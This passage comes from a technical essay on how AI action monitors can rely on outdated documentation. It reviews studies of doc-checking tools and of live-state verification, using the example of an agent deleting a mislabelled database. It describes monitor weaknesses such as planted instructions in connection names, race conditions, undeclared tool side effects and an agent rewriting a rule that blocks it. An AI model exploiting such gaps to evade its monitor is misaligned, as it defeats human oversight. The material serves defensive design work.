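The author later replayed one of these failures. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to add a skill file, which made the counts in other documents wrong. In all three runs without the check, the agent left at least one old count in place. In both runs it completed with the check, its first attempt to save the change failed with a message giving the exact lines and the true number, and the agent corrected the counts. In a third run with the check, it declined the task for an unrelated reason. The sample is small, but the result depends little on chance because the check rejects a wrong count whatever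 the model does.

Such checks can also block harmless actions. Another of the author's safeguards searched for the text of dangerous commands, and it blocked an edit that only quoted one.

### Asking a language model to compare

Most sentences in a document are too imprecise to check with a test like ArchUnit's, but a language model can read them. Simply asking a model to find inconsistencies works badly. When Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 in *DocPrism*, the model flagged more than 90% of functions as inconsistent with their documentation. Many of the flags were only for details of the code that the documentation left out, as almost any description does.

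DocPrism has the model fill in a form instead. The model summarises the documentation and the code, then answers three yes-or-no questions, with an explanation for each yes:

- Does the text promise something that the code doesn't do?
- Does the text contradict the code?
- Does the code do something that the text leaves out?

Ordinary software then discards the answers to the last question. A prompt that defined the three categories and told the model not to report omissions still flagged 98% of 52 Python functions, while DocPrism flagged 14%.

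The main test covered 1,991 functions from 20 popular projects in four programming languages. DocPrism flagged 337 of them (17%), and reviewers confirmed an error in the code or its documentation for 211 of those (63%). That is about 11% of all the functions tested, and the true share is probably higher because nobody checked the functions that DocPrism passed. DocPrism's detection rate of 71% comes from the smaller Python set, which seems to have contained only about seven inconsistent functions.

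About a third of the mistaken complaints arose because the model was given one function at a time, without information about what the other functions called by that function would do. A monitor that is given a command but not the script it runs has the same weakness.

I would not use DocPrism unchanged on tool descriptions. It discards omissions to spare developers pointless alarms, but an omission can be the most dangerous error for a monitor. If a tool lists old orders and also deletes them, but its description mentions only the listing, DocPrism would discard the omission. The checker that Shi and colleagues used on MCP tools counts such undeclared side effects.

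#### Why published accuracy can be misleading

The accuracy of an earlier model, C4RLLaMA, depended heavily on the test. Xu and colleagues sampled its warnings on a standard collection of examples and found that 83% were correct. On real Java functions, the model flagged every one, and only 8% of the sampled warnings were correct. The standard collection pairs an old comment with newer code, a combination that never existed in any project.

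The labels in that collection are also unreliable, because they mark an old comment as wrong whenever a developer changed it together with the code. Zhong, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *CCISOLVER*, inspected 600 examples labelled inconsistent and found that 274 (45.67%) were not. In most of these, the developer had only added or removed some information. Their detector has an F1 score of 89.54%, but its examples come from the same kind of edit history, so it may do worse on documents in their current state.

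### Auditing a whole repository

The hardest errors to find are those that appear only when someone compares distant files, or a file with its history. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested a monthly audit in which an agent reads the whole repository and reports outdated statements. The answer key contained 47 real ones, which the author had since corrected, and 20 invented ones planted for the test. Each model ran the audit three times:

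| Model | Real errors found | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% | 83% |

Opus had Haiku read the files, which may explain why it did worse than Sonnet on the real errors. In every run, at least 93% of the findings were correct, so a reported error was nearly always worth fixing. But an audit that found nothing would be weak evidence that the documents were right.

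Sonnet's three runs of the audit together found 64% of the errors. They would have found about 87% if each run had had an independent 50% chance of catching each error. All nine runs, across the three models, missed the same 12 errors. Those errors were evidently hard for every model to find, and more runs of the same audit would probably have added little.

The audits were best at finding errors where one current file contradicted another. Together, the nine runs found 30 of 37 such errors, but only 2 of the 5 that could be found only through the edit history. Among the planted errors, they found wrong schedules every time, but they found wrong descriptions of what a script does, the kind that matters most to a monitor, only a third of the time.

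Every model found planted errors much more easily than real ones, so a test that uses only planted errors will overstate how well an audit works. Even the 50% may be too high, because an earlier audit by a model originally found 22 of the 47 real errors.

### Checking assumptions about outside services

Runbooks and similar procedures also depend on things outside the repository, such as web addresses and software versions. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, studied skill documents, written procedures that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Their tool, SkillGuard, identifies the details a procedure relies on, such as a version number in an installation command, and then checks only those. It doesn't check the same number if it appears in a comment.

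The researchers compared several methods on the same collection of documents, where they knew what had changed:

| Method | Outdated documents found | False alarms on current documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for outdated software packages | 11% | 10% |
| Comparing text | 30% | Few |
| Testing every address, version and setting | 30% | 40% |
| Extracting assumptions with one model prompt | 45% | 0% |
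| SkillGuard with the best of five models | 76% | 0% |
| Running the procedure (simulated) | All | None |

With the weakest of the five models, SkillGuard found only 24%. It also did worse without a list of known changes to compare against. In a test on 49 real skill documents, 22 were outdated, and SkillGuard flagged 12 of those (55%). It also flagged two others, which looked like false alarms at first but later turned out to be correct.

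Running the procedure is the most reliable check, but Fan and colleagues treat it as an upper limit because it needs a complete working environment. Running many runbooks would also be unsafe outside a test system, since their steps restart or delete things. A test system can also differ from the live one in the way that matters.

### Learning from corrected answers

All of the methods so far compare the document's text with something else, but when information is missing, there may be no text to compare. *Mind the Gap* uses people's corrections to find what is missing. One agent drafts an answer to a support ticket, and a second compares the draft with the engineer's reply and records what the documentation lacked. A third drafts and checks new text, which a person must approve.

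In 43 days, the system handled 499 tickets and recorded 92 gaps. More than 90% of the gaps were missing text rather than outdated text, which matches the complaints about runbooks at Microsoft. The records list all 92 as fixed, but only 7 have a matching entry in the documentation's edit history. Drafting a correction took less than five minutes, but nobody measured how long people spent reviewing the drafts.

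The study tested the repairs by having the agent answer 35 of the tickets again after the documentation had changed. A panel of language models preferred the new answer in 71.4% of cases, and a blinded human check gave a similar figure. This is an easy test, because the new text came from the engineer's reply to the same ticket. The study did not test whether the repairs improved answers to related tickets.

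A team could apply the method to a monitor by treating each block that a person overrules as a ticket, with the person's reason as the correction. But only false blocks would regularly produce such corrections. Nobody reports a deletion that seemed to go well, so the team wouldn't discover false approvals until somebody noticed the damage.

### Correcting the right side

Repair is easier than detection once someone knows exactly what is wrong. When Fan and colleagues told a model only that a skill document was outdated, it repaired the document in 10% of cases. The rate rose to 60% when they plainly described the change, and to 78% when they gave the faulty detail, its location and the evidence. READU correctly repaired 217 of the 244 errors it found, while Zhong and colleagues report a 65% success rate for code comments.

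These tools edit the documentation, so they help only when the documentation is what's wrong. DocPrism, by Xu and colleagues, therefore explains the conflict and leaves the decision to a developer. In *Mind the Gap*, a person also approves every change.

That approval is even more important for documents that a monitor reads, because without it an agent could rewrite a rule that blocks its next action.

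### Review dates and legal duties

The most familiar safeguard is a scheduled review. Some US and North American rules make it compulsory where outdated records could cause serious harm:

| Rule | Record | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| US process-safety rule (29 CFR 1910.119) | Operating procedures for hazardous chemical processes | Review as often as necessary, and certify every year that they are current and accurate |
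| North American grid standard CIP-010-4 | Baseline configuration of control systems, such as software, open network ports and security patches | Update within 30 days of a change that departs from it; for the highest-impact systems, look for changes at least every 35 days |
| US federal directive BOD 23-01 (2022) | Devices on the networks of civilian agencies | Run automated discovery every seven days |

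The time between reviews makes a large difference to how many statements are wrong. Suppose that 1% of statements go out of date each month, the rate for file paths in context files, and that every review corrects all the errors. With a yearly review, 11% of the statements would be wrong just before the next one, and about 6% on average. With a review every 35 days, the average would be about 0.6%. Real reviews miss errors, so the true figures would be higher.

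The rules also require different kinds of evidence. The grid standard and the federal directive require an organisation to look at the systems themselves. An employer can sign the annual certificate after only reading the procedures, although the rule is meant to keep the procedures in line with current practice.

Evidence of compliance is patchy. During a national programme of refinery inspections, inspectors cited the operating procedures section of the process-safety rule more often than most other sections, though some of those citations may have been for missing or incomplete procedures rather than outdated ones. CIP-010 has regularly been among the most frequently violated grid security standards. Citations cover only the places that inspectors examined, so they can't be used to estimate what share of organisations keep accurate records. The federal audits that found incomplete inventories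 at several agencies looked at different records from the weekly network scans.

The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The refinery was subject to the process-safety rule, which had been in force for more than a decade. The US Chemical Safety Board still concluded that the startup procedure was outdated and ineffective, and that this had led operators to believe they could change it or didn't have to follow it.

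A recent date can be misleading. The reviewer may have read the document without looking at the system, or may have checked only one part, even though the date usually covers all of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that "change frequency is not correctness" and advises giving each rule an owner, a reason, an event that triggers a review and a condition for deleting it. For the shop's label, any migration that touched the database would have triggered a review, regardless of the date.

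A review note is more useful if it records what the reviewer found. "On 1 December, no customer-facing service was connected to this database" gives a monitor more information than "Reviewed on 1 December", and somebody can check it again. The note would still be out of date on 2 December if the migration took place overnight.

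## How can a monitor check the live system before it decides?

A monitor can pause a risky action, run read-only queries on the system that the action would change, and use the results to decide whether to allow it. If the action is irreversible, such as deleting a database, the monitor has to check beforehand because a later check can't undo the damage. Live checks take time, need extra access and expose the monitor to text that attackers may have written. They also can't show what the company permits, even when they show what a database is doing.

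### A second agent that looks before each change

Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, describe a system that makes such checks during everyday computer tasks. In their example, a user asks an agent to order the items on a checklist in an email. The shopping cart already contains three other items from earlier browsing, so an agent that orders the whole cart buys those too. ACCORD works as follows:

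1. Before any task starts, software lists the functions that change something. It takes this from the type of web request where it can. Otherwise, a language model classifies each function from its signature and description.
2. The agent proposes an action. If the action calls a listed function, ACCORD pauses it.
3. A second agent receives the action, the user's request and the record so far. It picks out the conditions in the request and anything the first agent has assumed, such as an empty cart.
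4. The second agent looks for evidence in the record and runs read-only queries for whatever is missing. Software blocks any query that would change something.
5. It approves or rejects the action. After a rejection, the first agent receives the evidence, or a list of queries to run, and proposes a new action.

ACCORD's first step has the same weakness as MCP's read-only annotation. If a tool's description presents a deletion as a lookup, ACCORD may never pause the deletion.

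On AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated apps for things like email and shopping, ACCORD raised the share of completed tasks for all three models:

| Model | Normal tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 63.7% → 78.0% | 42.0% → 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1% → 92.3% | 73.4% → 84.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4% → 81.5% | 63.1% → 69.8% |

On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the second agent described the current state before each action rather than giving verdicts, and the first agent then chose its action again. Success rose by 7.4 points for both models in the main test.

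Most of the gain on AppWorld came from two prompts that told the first agent to explore and to inspect content instead of guessing. With GPT-5-mini, the first agent reached 72.0% on normal tasks and 60.4% on harder ones with the prompts alone, so the second agent added only 6.0 and 2.2 points. The prompt to explore at the start, used by itself, lowered the score slightly from 63.7% to 61.9%. Jiang, Qian and colleagues explain that the agent collected facts before anyone knew which ones its later actions would depend on.

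Reviewing an action without new evidence also did harm. When GPT-5-mini only criticised and refined its own proposals, completion of normal tasks fell to 60.1%, and the model often rejected actions because of false assumptions about the apps. Having the evidence is not enough either. In 11 of 30 failed AppWorld runs without ACCORD, the agent never obtained the information it needed, and in 10 it overlooked information it already had.

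ACCORD is designed to complete more tasks, and some of its settings would be unsuitable for a safety monitor. The second agent has instructions to approve an action when it can't determine whether the action is correct. After a fixed number of rejections, the software runs rejected actions anyway. The second agent may also accept earlier output in the record as evidence, although the system could have changed since. A monitor for deletions should refuse when in doubt, never allow an action just because it has been proposed repeatedly, and run its own query just before deciding.

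*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) checks an agent's actions with ordinary code instead of a second model. Before an airline's AI agent changes a booking, a piece of code called a gate reads the relevant records and checks the change against a written rule, such as the baggage allowance for the passenger's cabin and membership. The gate then allows the change or rejects it with a reason. The gates prevented some failures in which an agent would have silently left the database in the wrong state, but somebody has to anticipate and program each rule.

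### Overseers that see only the transcript

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested supervisors that could not query the system themselves. They oversaw agents working in the simulated back office of an online shop, where traps included outdated refund policies alongside current ones and boxes whose printed batch number was out of date. Before each refund, cancellation, email, stock change or final report, a supervisor model saw the run so far and the pending action. It could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it with another.

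To measure the effect, the researchers restored the state just before the intervention. They let the agent continue five times after the replacement and five times after its original action, then compared the success rates. Each supervisor saw 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success:

| Supervisor | Change in success, failing runs | Interventions in succeeding runs | Change in success, succeeding runs |
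|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | 0.0 |

Interventions therefore helped many failing runs and on average did not harm good ones. In the good runs, supervisors mostly substituted one refund or email for another, and the agent still finished the task. Individual corrections can still do harm. In a companion test, where models diagnosed failed runs afterwards, one model changed the amount of a refund. The agent then succeeded in none of five continuations, compared with three of five after its original action.

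Failing runs made up 71% of the test, far more than a company would tolerate. If 50 of 1,000 runs were going to fail, a supervisor that interrupted runs at the same rates as Gemini 3.8 Flash would stop about 48 of them, along with about 76 of the 950 good runs.

The supervisors had some access to live data, because they could replace an action with a lookup whose result the agent then received. On failing runs, 81% of GPT-6.1 Sol's interventions were lookups, compared with 41–48% for the others, and they tended to come early. GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest effect, although it was among the best at diagnosing the same failures afterwards. Canale and Soulis point out that an early lookup leaves the later decision to the agent, which can repeat its mistake. This and ACCORD's result for early exploration suggest that a monitor should collect evidence immediately before the decision and use that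 evidence itself.

ACCORD and ReplayRCA used different agents, tasks and measures, so comparing their gains doesn't reveal how much live access adds.

### Comparing declared and actual infrastructure

The command `terraform plan` reads the live resources from the cloud provider, compares them with those a team has declared in its Terraform files, and lists the changes that would make the live resources match the files. `terraform apply` makes those changes. Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, does something similar continuously. If the team has declared three copies of the shop's website and one crashes, a program called a controller detects that only two are running and starts another.

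A monitor could use this output in two ways. When an agent proposes `terraform apply`, the monitor could read the plan, which lists every resource the command would delete. When an agent proposes to delete a server directly, a difference between the server and its declaration would be a reason to distrust the declaration and look further. A match is much weaker evidence that the declaration is correct, as the shop's matching "staging" tags showed.

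Automatic correction can undo a change that people need. Suppose an attacker floods the shop with requests, and an engineer blocks the attacker's addresses by hand in a firewall that Terraform manages. Nobody adds the block to Terraform's files, so when an agent runs `terraform apply` the next morning for an unrelated change, Terraform may remove the block. A monitor should therefore not assume that a difference between the files and the live system is an error.

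*Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* takes the opposite approach. Its system, NSync, reads the record of calls to the cloud provider and updates the configuration files to match what people changed. NSync's accuracy was 0.97 on 372 cases from five Terraform projects. It would preserve the 3 a.m. block, but it would also write an unauthorised change into the files. Before allowing a correction in either direction, the monitor should find out whether anyone approved the change that caused the difference.

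### Verified documents

A monitor can also check the document itself at the moment of decision. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, describe a document store that by default gives agents only the latest published version. In its stricter mode, somebody other than the author must approve each version, while the default mode approves new documents automatically. Each version also has a hash that depends on the one before:

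`hash(n) = SHA-256(hash(n−1) : content hash : version number : editor : time)`

If somebody alters an old version or its date, that version's hash and all the following ones stop matching. The store also logs which version an agent read, so an investigator can find out what a decision relied on.

The researchers tested ContextNest on 30 questions where an archived version contradicted the current one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 97% correctly with ContextNest, 93% with a keyword search that included archived versions, and 90% with a keyword search of current versions only. Each gap is one question, and the search that included archived versions did slightly better than the one that excluded them, so the test is weak evidence that removing old versions improves answers. In at least one case, though, the search returned an archived version and the model confidently gave the outdated answer.

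A verified version can still describe the system incorrectly. The hash shows that nobody has altered the text since publication, and the approval shows that a reviewer accepted it at the time. The shop's outdated notes could pass both checks and be the latest version, because the migration changed the database but not the file. Sulpovar and colleagues say that ContextNest doesn't protect against a reviewer who approves false content, and they leave authorising actions to other systems.

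One of its features, the source node, comes closer to solving the problem. A source node is a document that contains instructions for fetching live data rather than the data itself. The shop could replace "holds test data" with instructions for listing the database's connections. Reviewers would then approve the instructions, and the monitor would get a current list unless it used a cached one.

### Deferring the decision

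Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, an open specification for monitors, includes a verdict for cases where the evidence is insufficient or conflicting. The monitor can defer, so that the action waits while the monitor or a person collects more information. The specification requires this in three situations:

- A rule refers to information that the session doesn't yet contain.
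- Two rules of equal priority lead to different verdicts.
- The monitor's confidence, if it calculates one, falls below a set threshold.

If nobody resolves the question in time, the monitor denies the action by default. Later actions that depend on the deferred one must also wait, and once too many are waiting, the monitor denies new ones.

None of the three conditions would have applied under the shop's original rules. The label was there, the rules didn't conflict, and the notes gave the monitor no reason for doubt. The monitor would defer only if the rule on deletions also referred to live connections, because the session wouldn't contain that information until somebody ran a query. The company therefore has to write rules that require evidence that could contradict the label. It can't do this for every action, because too many unresolved cases make a system unusable. Errico calls this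 problem deferral fatigue and lists it as open.

### What to query before deleting `shop-staging`

Suppose the shop adds such a rule and lets the monitor query the database, which runs on PostgreSQL. When the agent asks to delete `shop-staging`, the monitor could look in several places:

| What to check | Sign of live use | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Current connections | Connections from the website's servers | A job that runs once a night |
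| Number of rows added, read twice ten minutes apart | The number rises | Activity outside those ten minutes |
| Time of the newest order | An order from the last hour | The difference between real and test orders |
| Settings of the running services | The website's settings contain this database's address | A service that nobody listed |
| The provider's connection history for the past month | Steady connections since the migration | A quarterly report |

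The first check might be:

`SELECT client_addr, count(*) FROM pg_stat_activity WHERE datname = 'shop-staging' GROUP BY client_addr;`

If the query returns 40 connections from the website's servers, the monitor should block the deletion, regardless of the label. It should then send the database's owner the label and the query result, with the time of the query.

The monitor should not change the label on its own. The connections look the same whether the label is out of date or an engineer broke the rule against customer data on staging, so the owner has to decide whether to correct the label or the system.

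Finding no connections would be weaker evidence, because the database might be a standby copy or serve only that quarterly report. If every check comes back empty and the company's exception for staging databases applies, the monitor could allow the deletion after a backup. If a query fails, the monitor should defer and eventually deny the action rather than rely on the label.

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes a safeguard that might also help. Its judge evaluates agents after the fact from recorded evidence, and it must name possible violations before it can open any of that evidence. A monitor that had to write down "customers may be using this database" before checking the live system would be less likely to look only for evidence that confirms the label.

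### The costs of looking

Checking the live system adds delay. Agents with ACCORD had made an average of 40.2 read calls by the tenth change in a normal AppWorld task, compared with 24.3 without it. Reasoning about each action also takes time, even without live queries. ReplayRCA's supervisors wrote about 1,000 to 8,700 tokens per check, and an average run had 17 points where they might have to check. A company could reserve model-run investigations for actions it can't undo and use simple coded checks for the rest.

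A monitor that can read every database is an attractive target for attackers. ACCORD gave its second agent the first agent's access tokens and relied on software to block changes. A separate account would be safer, and PostgreSQL can let such an account read connection statistics but not customers' orders. AARM recommends limiting each credential to one kind of operation, so that a credential for reading can't be used to write. This would also limit the damage if a supposedly read-only tool had an undeclared side effect.

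**Hostile text.** Anthropic keeps most tool results away from Claude Code's monitor because they could contain planted instructions. Even a list of connections carries this risk. Each program that connects to PostgreSQL can choose the name it appears under, so an attacker could name a connection "obsolete test job, safe to delete". The query above avoids this by returning only addresses and counts, which can't contain a message.

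*Trident* (2026) applies the same principle more broadly. Before each decision, ordinary software copies specified fields from trusted records into the monitor's rules, without using a language model. In the paper's example, an agent has to pay a caterer. The software takes the account number from the company's vendor records, so a different number planted in an email fails the check.

This design also keeps out unexpected information. The monitor would never see a database comment such as "live since the migration" unless somebody had specified that field in advance. The loss is small for a deletion, where the monitor can answer most of the factual question from a few numbers, but larger for an unfamiliar incident, where nobody knows beforehand which field will matter. The trusted record can also be out of date.

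The system can change after the monitor queries it but before the action runs. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* with 16 infrastructure operations on PostgreSQL, having another program make a change between the check and the write. Checking first and writing separately led to unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check.

Making the check part of the write prevented these errors. One kind of guard rejected the write if the record had changed in any way, which also blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe. Another rejected it only if a stated condition, such as "validation passed", no longer held. This guard blocked none of the safe actions and added a fraction of a millisecond, but it missed all five hazards that the written conditions didn't cover.

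In *Mind the Gap* (unrelated to the Amazon study of that name), Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied the same weakness in agents. Combining three defences, including one that merged the check and the action into a single tool, reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%.

PostgreSQL's command for deleting a database has a useful condition of this kind: it fails while anyone else is connected, unless the user forces it. A cloud provider's command for deleting the whole server may have no such condition. If it doesn't, the monitor should run its query as late as possible.

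### Facts and permissions

Live checks can correct a monitor's information about the current state, but people still supply the rules. In the airline example, the database shows a passenger's cabin and membership, while the baggage allowance comes from a written policy. If the airline changed the allowance and nobody updated the gate, the gate would apply the old allowance to current data.

Similarly, a year without connections to a database doesn't show whether the shop must keep its old orders for a tax audit, and heavy traffic doesn't show that anybody approved that use. A monitor's instructions should therefore tell it to trust live results over documents on facts, such as which programs are connected, but to rely on the approved policy or the person responsible for what is permitted.

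Many rules combine a permission with a factual claim. The shop's exception was "Deleting staging databases is fine, because they hold only test data." No query can confirm or refute the permission, but the monitor can test the claim that the databases hold only test data. If the newest order came from a customer a minute ago, the reason for the permission no longer holds, and the monitor should ask a person before relying on the permission. If the engineers had left out the reason, the monitor would have had less to check.
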